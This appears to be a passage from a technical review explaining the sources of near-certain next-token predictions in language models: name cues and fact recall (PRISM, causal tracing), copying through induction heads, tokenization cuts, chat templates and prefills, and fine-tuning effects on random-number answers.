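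ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

At ρ = 0.95 this is at least 0.95, so a perfectly calibrated model would make a near-certain prediction about a person it had never encountered. The prediction would be wrong for up to one person in twenty.

As ρ increased, methods based on the model's uncertainty and classifiers that use its internal states both became less reliable at detecting made-up answers. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models gave this answer less often when there was a strong surname cue, and models with a billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million.

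They looked for a similar effect in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 by asking factual questions and counting how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When these appeared together more often, both models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. This supports a role for association in general, but doesn't isolate the effect of names. They also measured stated confidence and repetition, not token probabilities.

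Matched names test current models more directly. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took 995 public figures and gave each up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated one matched for region and gender. They put each name into the same short text, which might mention only that the person had joined a choir, and asked for the person's occupation, age group and country. They told the model to use only the text, so the correct response was always that it couldn't determine the answer.

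GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the unrelated control name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. The control names suggest a similar background, so these differences are good evidence that the model had memorised facts about the person. The difference for country may be smallest partly because a control name from the same region suggests the same country. Of the answers that the text didn't support, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal that they lacked support in the text.

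Another approach is to make the name less useful for picking the answer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a 572-million-parameter model on English and then on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of a test question. They then asked it in Persian about facts it had answered correctly in English, giving it five possible answers to choose from. In the easy version of the test, they drew the four wrong answers at random from other questions about the same relation. In the hard version, the wrong birthplaces for an Iranian were other major Iranian cities. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, accuracy fell from 55.2% in the easy version to 25.0% in the hard one, where random guessing would score 20%. For globally known subjects, it fell only from 48.7% to 41.5%.

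Persian names probably explain much of the larger drop, because they are enough to rule out most foreign cities. The 25.0% is imprecise, though, since the model had answered only about 24 of the Persian-related facts correctly in English. A single fact can be checked in a similar way, by choosing a person whose name points to the wrong answer. The French writer Albert Camus had a French name but was born in Algeria, so a near-certain "Algeria" for his birthplace can't come from the sound of his name.

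A name cue can itself depend on memory of other people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts nationality by having a model list famous people who share the name and then taking a vote. For example, "Tanaka" brings up the politician Kakuei Tanaka, which points to Japan. This shows that models can use such memories when prompted, but not that they do so when simply completing a sentence.

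The names in a prompt don't always affect factual recall. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that lead to a fact through a surrounding context. Replacing invented names with real ones had no consistent effect. In English prompts, replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones usually changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Names are most likely to act as cues when the question is about something they predict, such as nationality.

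### PRISM: sorting predictions by likely source

Saynova and colleagues combined several of these checks in PRISM, a method that uses three criteria to collect examples of different kinds of prediction from a particular model. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, using seven relations such as place of birth, citizenship and field of work.

*Fact completion* requires the prompt to state a subject and a relation, and the predicted token to be the right type of answer. A place name qualifies after "was born in", but "the" does not.

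A *confident prediction* must be among the model's top three answers for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. An answer in the top three for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.

*No dependence on heuristics* means that the answer doesn't rest on superficial cues. PRISM checks for three kinds. The first is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when Llama 2 7B completed "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim". The second is name cues, which PRISM tests by prompting the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same with "city", and checking whether the answer is among the top ten tokens. The third is prompt bias, which PRISM tests by replacing the subject with a pronoun or a general noun and checking the top ten again.

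The criteria define four scenarios, shown here with GPT-2 XL's answers:

| Scenario | Criteria | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Not a fact completion | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | Fact completion, not confident | Real but obscure | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (wrong) |
| Heuristics recall | Confident, with one type of cue | Invented | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" |
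| Exact fact recall | Confident and correct, with no cue found | Real and fairly well known | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

In PRISM, a "confident" answer is one that ranks in the top three for at least five paraphrases, whatever its probability, so it is not necessarily a near-certain prediction. An answer can pass with a probability of 0.03 if it ranks third for five paraphrases, but an answer with a probability of 0.99 for one paraphrase fails if it is missing from the top three for all the others. The test is stricter for relations with fewer paraphrases. Place of birth has only five, so an answer must rank in the top three for all of them, while country of origin has 16.

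The invented names are a zero-exposure control, because a model can't have stored facts about someone who doesn't exist. Saynova and colleagues took them from an online name generator and removed any that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to things that don't exist, is stricter and discards any invented term that occurs even once in a corpus of billions of documents.

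Parts of an invented name may still be familiar to a model. GPT-2 XL linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. This was one of 1,771 cases in which the model answered consistently about an invented subject but PRISM's filters found no cue. There was about one such case for every five examples that the filters classified as heuristics. The filters clearly miss some cues, and could miss them for real people too.

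For this reason, PRISM also requires subjects in the exact-recall group to be popular, with a cut-off score of 1,000 based on Wikipedia page views in 2019. Popular subjects tend to appear more often in training data, which makes a stored fact more likely, but the relationship is loose. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) modelled how well language models recall scholarly references as an S-shaped function of model size and topic frequency. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models, and larger models recalled references on rarer topics. A cut-off that suits GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) may therefore be too high for a much larger model.

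In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 recent models what they knew about 4,685 people, projects and other entities. They scored recognition from 0 to 1, giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the question. Invented people scored at most 0.02, while invented papers scored 0.06 because some of their content could be guessed from their titles. Among real researchers, measures such as citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition, so prominence in a field is a poor substitute for checking whether a model knows anything about a person.

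Saynova and colleagues also used their filters to audit CounterFact, a dataset used in many studies of factual recall. They examined the 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier work had treated as recalled facts. The filters flagged 510 as possibly completed through heuristics: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for a name cue and 20 for both. Another check found 365 items whose subjects fell below the popularity cut-off, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The two groups share 172 items. About 478 items, or 40% of the total, had a popular subject and no detected cue.

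The 510 is better read as the number of items that *could* depend on a cue. The name filter flagged at least 175 of the 205 people it could check. Most people have a name that is common in their own country, so the filter will flag many facts that the model has stored. Discarding these facts works for PRISM, which aims to collect clear examples rather than classify every prediction, but not for an auditor who needs a verdict on one particular answer.

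### Causal tracing

Instead of changing the prompt, researchers can also examine the network while it produces an answer. Current language models process text in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Causal tracing estimates which of these internal states matter for a prediction. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, describe the procedure, which requires three runs:

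1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. The researcher records the probability of the answer and all the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, so that the model can no longer identify it. The probability of the answer usually falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one internal state from the clean run, then measures how much of the probability returns.

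The indirect effect of that state is the gain from restoring it:

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Saynova and colleagues divide this by the size of the original change:

normalised IE = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

If the answer's probability is 0.96 in the clean run, 0.06 in the corrupted run and 0.51 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.45 and the normalised effect is 0.5. Repeating the restored run for each layer and token position maps where the important processing happens. Without normalisation, near-certain predictions dominate an average of such maps, because an answer with a clean-run probability of 0.05 can lose or regain little.

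In the corrupted run, adding noise to the subject *raised* the probability of the answer for 22 of the 1,209 CounterFact items, and the filters had flagged 18 of these for prompt bias. Among them were prompts of the form "X is affiliated with the religion of", for which GPT-2 XL always answered "Islam". BERT favoured "Christian" on a very similar prompt, so prompt bias has to be measured separately for each model and wording.

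The maps, averaged over 1,000 examples per scenario, differed. For exact recall, the most important states were those of the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token ("gren", say, if the model splits "Lindgren" into "Lind" and "gren"). This fits the common view that these modules retrieve stored facts about the subject. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. For heuristics, causal tracing showed no decisive position.

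A second method, attention knockout, stops the last token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens, over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It had little effect on heuristic answers, but blocking the other words lowered their probability by about 20%. From this and a related test, Saynova and colleagues conclude that heuristic answers mainly emerge in the MLPs at the last token.

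The result makes sense for prompt bias, where blocking the subject raised the probability. It is more surprising for name cues, where the probability fell only slightly even though the cue comes only from the name. Information about the name may reach the last token by other routes, for example through the words in between.

Mixing the scenarios hides these differences. When Saynova and colleagues combined 330 exact-recall examples with 670 examples of guessing or heuristics, the average map again pointed to the middle layers at the subject. A researcher who saw only that map might conclude that the model had recalled all 1,000 answers.

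The pattern also depends on the model. Choe and colleagues applied causal tracing to 17 models and found that in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention modules at the subject mattered more than MLPs. They used 100 correct CounterFact completions without first separating recall from heuristics, so their averages may also mix the two. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token were important in every language model it tested, with both attention and MLPs involved. The important positions may therefore be more consistent across models than the important module types.

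### One prediction or an average?

Most of these results are averages, and an individual map can look quite different. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the causal-tracing map of a single prediction. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four scenarios.

For GPT-2 XL, it recognised 180 of 250 exact-recall examples and mistook 52 for heuristics. Its exact-recall labels were correct 80% of the time, but this figure depends on all four scenarios being equally common. If only a tenth of the predictions were exact recall and the other three scenarios were equally common, the same error rates would make those labels correct only about 57% of the time.

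The classifier may also have learned to detect whether the subject is familiar, rather than whether the model recalled or guessed the answer. All the heuristics examples have invented subjects and all the exact-recall examples have popular ones, so familiarity alone could separate the two groups well. Such a classifier would fail on a well-known person whose birthplace the model had guessed from the name. Testing the classifier on real people whose names suggest the wrong country would help to rule this out.

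Causal tracing also gave different results for high- and low-probability predictions within the same scenario. The maps described above come from the most probable predictions. In the least probable ones, the last token had a larger effect. Exact recall tends to produce higher probabilities than guessing, so differences in probability could explain some of the apparent difference between the scenarios. Saynova and colleagues suggest that their measure of confidence may need improvement, or that models may process high- and low-probability answers differently.

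The high-probability group contains the top-ranked predictions in each scenario, not those above a fixed threshold such as 0.95. One would need to compare recalled and cued answers with the same probability to learn whether causal tracing can distinguish a recalled "Sweden" from one suggested by the name when both are near-certain.

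## How the prompt itself can fix the next token

A prompt can also fix the next token without a stored fact, a name cue or a familiar phrase. The model may copy a token from earlier in the prompt, the prompt may end partway through a token, or its formatting may allow only one token at the measured position.

### Copying from earlier text

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular web-text training dataset, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Many of these must be words like "the", which a model can predict without looking back. But names, technical terms and program variables also recur, so a model that learns to copy them will predict text better.

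Researchers have worked out how small models do this. An attention module contains several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. Two kinds of head form an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace it on the sequence "a b c a b":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one step back from each position and records which token it finds there. The position of "c" now carries the information "preceded by b".
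2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "b" looks for a position that carries "preceded by b", and finds "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" to the output, which raises the logit of "c" as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the token to be copied and the later cue share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

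None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean. The standard test for induction heads therefore uses random tokens, which also rules out help from ordinary word statistics, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) points out. Fittschen and colleagues gave their models a sequence of 128 random tokens twice and measured each head's attention, during the repeat, to the token it would need to copy. They also wrote an induction circuit by hand into an untrained 127-million-parameter model. After training on 30 million words, this model predicted English as well as one that had started with 100 million words of earlier English training (a perplexity of about 71 for both, against 88 for a model with neither the circuit nor the earlier training). The hand-written circuit contained no information about any language, so a model can copy a passage without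 having stored any of it.

The prompt can make a token highly probable even without an exact repeat of the current context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can score every earlier position by how much of its context matches the current one, even if the matching tokens have gaps between them. The weight of each position grows exponentially with the overlap. If a contract has already stated "The tenant shall give thirty days' written notice", "notice" can therefore become highly probable in a later clause about the landlord.

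Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured how fast repetition raises a token's probability. LLaMA-7B gave "A" a probability of 0.03 after "Answer is", but almost 1 when copies of the sentence "Answer is A" came first. Repeating a sentence of random tokens also raised its tokens' probabilities from near zero to almost 1. The researchers then kept only two tokens of each random sentence fixed and replaced the others at every repetition. The probability of the second fixed token rose to about 0.4 when it directly followed the first, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. A recurring pair of tokens is a much weaker cue than a recurring sentence, though the effects of several pairs can add up.

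A model can also create the repetition itself. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had Pythia-1.4B continue the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences with greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. They then wrote a second set of prompts that contained each looping phrase twice. Both sets produced the same loops, but the model gave the looping tokens high probabilities from the first cycle after the ordinary sentence openings, while the probabilities started much lower and climbed with each cycle after the constructed prompts. Some of the attention heads involved also differed, so identical repeated text can come from different mechanisms.

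Finding active induction heads doesn't show that the model relies on them either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated strings to the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, which made the induction heads more active. But on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, removing the most active 2% of these heads hurt performance most in models trained only on natural text, so the extra activity was apparently redundant.

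### When the prompt asks for a repeat

A model can be nearly certain of the next token when the prompt asks it to repeat something. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) told GPT-4 to repeat the user's message exactly and sent it each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time. The top prediction had an average probability of 97.85%, on average 96.15 percentage points higher than the second most likely token.

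These averages guarantee only that at least 57% of the tokens passed the 0.95 threshold, though the real share is probably much higher. Waligóra flagged about 1,600 tokens for low confidence. GPT-4 sometimes or usually failed to repeat 478 of them, probably because its training data contained hardly any examples of them. Many of the rest were harmless. For example, when the token was a tab followed by "project", GPT-4 gave some of the probability to the same word in capitals or with a space in front. Waligóra checked only for low confidence, so the scan would have missed any token that GPT-4 confidently replaced with another.

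A model can repeat nearly any text when asked to, so its success is not evidence that the text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues found that such prompts give the same results on training text and on text written after the training cutoff.

Copying is harder to notice when the answer appears somewhere in a long prompt than when the prompt simply asks the model to repeat something. Suppose an auditor gives a model the first 500 words of a news story about a mayor called Ilse Varnholt, whose full name appears six times in them. When the next sentence reaches "Ilse", the model gives "Varnholt" a probability of 0.99. This is weak evidence that the model memorised the story, because a model that had never seen it would probably make the same prediction. The first appearance of the name is better evidence, because the model has nothing to copy.

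The smallest edit that reveals copying is to change the token wherever it appeared earlier and leave the rest of the prompt alone. In "a b c a b", this means replacing "c" with "d", and in the news story, changing every earlier "Varnholt" to "Kestner". If "Kestner" then becomes near-certain, the model is copying. If "Varnholt" stays near-certain, the model has some other source for it. A result in between is harder to interpret, because both a stored name and a copied one may be influencing the prediction. Replacing the token is more informative than deleting the earlier passage, because deletion also shortens the prompt and removes other clues.

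### Prompts that end inside a token

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, although other splits would spell the same words. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can be a single token or the sequence "un", "bel", "ievable". A model is trained almost entirely on text split in the tokenizer's usual way, so it learns which tokens follow each other in that split. A prompt that forces a different split can therefore lead to wrong predictions.

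*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "natural language processin". Llama-3.2-1B gives the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer has split the unfinished word into " process" and "in". In the training data, " processing" was always one token, so " process" and "in" were never followed by "g". The model has correctly learned that this pair of tokens indicates some other word. If the prompt stops after "natural language", the model gives the token " processing" a probability of 0.788.

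The same problem can occur at the end of a suffix. After "natural language", the string " processin" has a probability of about 0.00001, although every text that continues with " processing" also contains it. The model's probability for the tokens " process" and "in" excludes the cases where the full word is a single token. A suffix cut after a fixed number of characters may therefore look far less probable than it is.

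English prompts that end with a complete word rarely run into this problem, because most tokenizers attach each space to the word after it and don't let a token extend across a space. But a space at the end of a prompt does cause trouble. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The next token, " one", had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005 and the most likely next token became "ills". An auditor who left that space in by accident would conclude that GPT-2 didn't know the proverb.

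Newer tokenizers may bring the problem to ordinary English prompts. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained models with tokens that span several words, such as " by the way". With such a vocabulary, a prompt that ends in "by the" may stop inside a token even though both words are complete.

### How often it happens and how much it costs

Xu, Liu and colleagues looked for natural prompts with this fault in Chinese, German and program code. Chinese has no spaces between words, German joins words into long compounds, and in code several punctuation marks often form one token. They first counted how many word boundaries fell inside a token for seven tokenizers, using 1,000 Wikipedia entries in each of Chinese and German. For code, they counted the boundaries after punctuation marks in 200 snippets from each of six programming languages.

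They then built prompts that ended at such a boundary. Each prompt gave a sentence or a piece of code, asked the model to repeat it, and supplied the beginning of the repetition. In one version the repetition broke off after a complete word but inside a token. In the other it broke off slightly earlier, where that token began. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Text | Boundaries inside a token (range over tokenizers) | Correct when the prompt ends between tokens | Correct when it ends inside a token | Average fall in log probability |
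|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14–25% | 93.9% | 15.4% | 7.49 |
| German | 3–38% | 89.5% | 16.4% | 6.61 |
| Code | 16–68% | 88.5% | 5.1% | 7.53 |

If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 7.5 means that the right continuation became about 1,800 times less probable. The prompt contained the whole sentence, so the models should have been able to copy it easily, but one badly placed cut usually prevented this. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and some did worse. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text. Accuracy also fell by 30 percentage points or more when they tested translation and code completion instead of repetition.

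### Where the lost probability goes

A cut token clearly lowers the probability of the right continuation. Whether it also makes a wrong one *near-certain* depends on where the lost probability goes.

In principle, the way a prompt is tokenized can give all the probability to a single next token. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a language of two letters and a vocabulary of three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". Suppose the letter after an "A" is "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time. The tokenizer always merges two adjacent "A"s at the start of a text into "AA". If the prompt is a single "A", the next token can't be "A" or "AA", because the tokenizer would have merged the first two "A"s. A perfectly trained model therefore gives "B" a probability of 1, ten times its true frequency.

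A real vocabulary has many more alternatives. As a rough model, suppose the cut removes only the right continuation, which had a probability of 0.90, and the alternatives keep their relative proportions. If one alternative had a probability of 0.097, it would rise to 0.97. If 50 alternatives had shared the remaining 0.10 equally, each would rise only to 0.02.

The experiments don't show which case is more common. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe the wrong continuations that greedy decoding produced, such as an extra space, a skipped character or a different word with the same meaning, but they don't report the probabilities of these tokens or the entropy. For Qwen3-32B, the right continuation lost so much probability that the rest could have gone to one other token or been spread over thousands.

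Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on code fell from 99.6% to 4.0%, but the log probability of the right continuation fell by only 2.26 on average, which is about a tenfold drop in probability. If the model was close to certain before the cut, as its accuracy suggests, the right continuation still had an average probability of at least 0.1 afterwards. All the wrong tokens together then averaged at most 0.9, so a single wrong token can't have reached 0.95 every time, though it may have in many cases.

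An auditor can check for a cut without running the model at all. One tokenizes the prefix and suffix together, tokenizes them separately, and compares the results:

tokens(prefix + suffix) = tokens(prefix) followed by tokens(suffix)

If the two sides differ, a token crosses the boundary. The smallest revealing edit is to delete the end of the prompt, back to the start of that token, and measure again. For the proverb, this means deleting one space. The problem doesn't arise if the text is split after it has been tokenized, as in the usual extraction test with 50-token prefixes, and the model receives those same tokens.

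### Repairing a cut token

When the prompt has to end where it does, for instance because a programmer has paused in the middle of a word, software can correct for the cut. A simple method called token healing removes the last token of the prompt, restricts the next token to those that begin with the removed text, and then continues as usual. In the proverb, it removes the final space and requires a token that begins with a space, which makes " one" the most likely token again.

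Going back one token is sometimes not enough. Vieira and colleagues give the example of "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but the most probable token after " wor" that begins with "l" is "l" itself, so the prompt ends up unchanged. GPT-2 then produces "Hello, worlwide".

Exact methods consider every sequence of tokens that could produce the text of the prompt, including sequences whose last token extends beyond it. Vieira and colleagues call this set the covering. For a text s and a possible next character c,

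P(c | s) = (total probability of the covering of s followed by c) / (total probability of the covering of s)

For "Hello, worl", the sequence that ends in " world" has about 98% of the total probability, so "d" is the near-certain next character. The covering can contain a very large number of sequences, but a few of them usually have almost all the probability, and a program can find those quickly. Phan and colleagues derived a similar correction, which improved results by 18% on tests where a model fills a gap in code.

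Xu, Liu and colleagues compared token healing with ByteSampler, an exact method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025). With token healing, Qwen3-32B repeated 99.1% of the Chinese continuations correctly, 83.2% of the German ones and 94.1% of the code. With ByteSampler, which required about one extra run of the model per prompt, it repeated all of them correctly. Accuracy with ByteSampler was also higher than with prompts that ended between tokens, probably because those prompts were slightly shorter and gave the model less context.

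Most vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with a leading space and the same word without one. Exact methods also account for both, and an auditor who can't use such a method should at least add the two probabilities. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose random numbers, Ansari (2026) warns that scoring only "17" or only " 17" gives a plausible but wrong result, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

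### Templates and the position being measured

Chat software inserts a user's question into a template before passing it to the model. The template marks where each message begins and ends, and finishes with a marker that opens the model's turn. These markers are control tokens, which are usually hidden from the user. The template appears so often in a tuned model's training data that the model may predict the start of its turn with near certainty, whatever the question.

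Models that reason before they answer are a clear example. When Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B for a random number with the default template, the model gave a probability of 0.99965 to starting with a tag that opens a block of reasoning, and a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to starting with a number. Someone who recorded only the top probability would find a near-certain prediction unrelated to numbers, while rescaling the probabilities of the numbers to add up to 1 would mean comparing quantities too small to be meaningful.

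One remedy is to close the reasoning block in the template, so that the model continues as if its reasoning were over. Another is to write the first words of the model's turn, which is called a prefill. Ansari used "Answer: " so that a number would naturally come next.

Neither remedy guarantees an answer at the measured position. With the reasoning block closed and a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-0.6B assigned only 15% of its probability to replies containing only a number from 1 to 30. After the prefill, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned such replies a probability below 0.0001. Ansari therefore reports the total probability of all valid answers alongside their distribution. The calculation also includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because a "1" may be the whole answer or the beginning of "17".

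A prefill can also bring back the problem of cut tokens. In ordinary chat, a control token separates the question from the reply, so a question that ends mid-word has little effect on how the reply begins. With a prefill, the model has to continue directly from the supplied text. The prefill "Answer: " ends in a space, as the altered proverb does. Ansari counts both spellings of each number, which guards against part of the error.

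The format of worked examples in a prompt can also act as a template that determines what kind of answer comes next. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B several multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by a new question. They then masked the text of the example questions and options, leaving only the option letters, the word "Answer:" and the correct letters. The model was just as likely as before to reply with A, B, C or D. That probability dropped sharply when they replaced the option letters or the word "Answer:" with equivalents.

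Repeating the same answer in a prompt's worked examples can influence which answer the model gives. In one case, LLaMA-65B had to judge whether financial news was positive. After several examples with the answer "True", it also answered "True" for a report that revenue had fallen by 5%. An auditor who uses worked examples should vary their answers, or at least check whether varying them changes the prediction.

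To test whether a template is responsible, an auditor can start with the smallest edit, which is to replace only the question with an unrelated one. If the same token remains near-certain, the question isn't producing it. The auditor can then close the reasoning block or add a prefill. They should try at least two prefills with different wording, because an answer that is near-certain after only one of them may depend on that wording.

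Closing the reasoning block changes the model's behaviour as well as the position, and Ansari cautions that the results may not hold for Qwen3's default mode. Letting the model finish its reasoning first avoids this but allows copying again, because the reasoning often states the answer before the reply begins and the model can then repeat it with near-certainty. In that case, the answer's probability where it first appears in the reasoning is more informative.

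## How fine-tuning makes one answer near-certain

Fine-tuning can make a model near-certain of an answer even when nothing in the question favours that answer. The simplest example is a request for a random number, where the model has no correct answer to recall and the prompt contains no hint. The model can still become near-certain of one number because fine-tuning rewards answers differently from base training.

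### Scoring one answer at a time

Base training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning instead gives each response a score, and adjusts the weights to raise the average score:

average score = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i and rᵢ is its score. The average is highest when the best-scoring answer has all the probability, however small its lead. Developers often limit this effect by penalising the model for moving away from its starting distribution q. If the penalty has strength β, the best distribution becomes

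pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ / β)

Suppose 30 numbers start out equally likely, and raters score 17 slightly higher than the others as a convincing random number, with the others all scoring the same. For 17 to reach a probability of 0.95, exp(lead / β) must equal 19 × 29, where the lead is the difference in score between 17 and any other number. The lead must therefore be 6.3β, which is 0.63 when β = 0.1.

This kind of score does not reward variety. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that standard rewards assess each response separately, whereas a distribution is a property of many draws.

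Instruction tuning on example responses uses the same loss as base training, so in principle it could preserve an even spread of probability across answers. But the dataset is much smaller and may pair a prompt with only one response. The model can then lower its loss by giving that response a probability close to 1, and this may carry over to other prompts.

### Random numbers before and after tuning

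In October 2026, Ansari measured the effect by computing the probability of every number instead of sampling answers and counting them:

P(n) = Σᵥ [Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁)] × P(stop | prompt, v)

The sum covers two spellings of the number n, with and without a leading space, and vᵢ are the tokens of each spelling. The last factor is the probability that the answer ends after those tokens. Dividing P(n) by the total for all valid numbers gives the distribution among valid answers. This method has no sampling error, though it leaves out unusual spellings. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most likely number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and made up 0.587 of the valid samples.

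Ansari then measured how far each distribution was from uniform, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σₙ |P(n) − 1/N|

The total variation distance from uniform is the share of probability that would have to move to make all N numbers equally likely. It is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 − 1/N (0.967 for N = 30) when one number has all the probability.

The study covered 18 model lines with up to 8 billion parameters. In 15 of them, both the base and the tuned model gave usable answers, and in all 15 the tuned model was less uniform. These are some of the results for numbers from 1 to 30, at T = 1 and with the tuned models' answers prefilled:

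| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | P(17), base | P(17), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.031 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.178 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 | 0.199 | 0.957 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.038 | 0.190 |
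| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

Five of the 15 tuned models gave one number a probability above 0.95. The other ten had clear but weaker preferences, so tuning doesn't always produce near-certainty. The sampling settings were not responsible, since discarding the least likely tokens to keep only the top 95% of probability typically added just 0.035 to the distance.

The comparison is weaker because the base models were given two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned models were given a chat template. The examples may have made the base models' answers more varied. Ansari also used only one main wording of the request.

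### New habits and stronger ones

Tuning seems to have strengthened one existing habit and added a new one, avoiding round numbers. For the range 1 to 100, base models typically gave the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 about 0.92 of the share they would get if every number were equally likely, while tuned models gave them almost nothing. Results for shorter ranges point the same way but are less informative, because 10 and 20 are the only such numbers between 1 and 30.

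Fine-tuning strengthens the models' tendency to avoid the ends of the range. Base models gave the first and last numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times the average probability of the numbers in between. In tuned models, this ratio typically fell to 0.001 or less.

The preference for odd numbers is less consistent than the other habits. To measure it separately, Ansari removed the multiples of 5, both ends of the range and each model's favourite number. For 1 to 100, the remaining odd numbers were typically 2.09 times as likely as the even ones in tuned models and 1.16 times as likely in base models. For the ranges up to 20 and 30, about a third of the tuned results favoured even numbers.

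No single favourite number explains the results. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, but it was the top answer in only 13 of 33 results from tuned models. People also tend to avoid endpoints when they choose a random number, so the models may have learned some of these habits from human examples, though Ansari did not test this.

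### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model may keep giving one answer even when the prompt specifies how often each answer should appear. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answer.

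For some targets, the leading token's logit was more than 14 above the runner-up's. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split between the two tokens would require a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 17, but the API allowed at most 2.

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including some with step-by-step reasoning. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution instead, the distance was only 0.03.

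A model can describe a distribution by copying it from the prompt, which makes this contrast less surprising. A test with 100 American opinion-poll questions is more informative, since the prompts didn't contain the results. GPT-4o's descriptions of public opinion had an average distance of 0.22 from the real responses, compared with 0.46 for its combined answers when it responded as 100 different people. The model evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect, though it may have learned some of it from published poll results.

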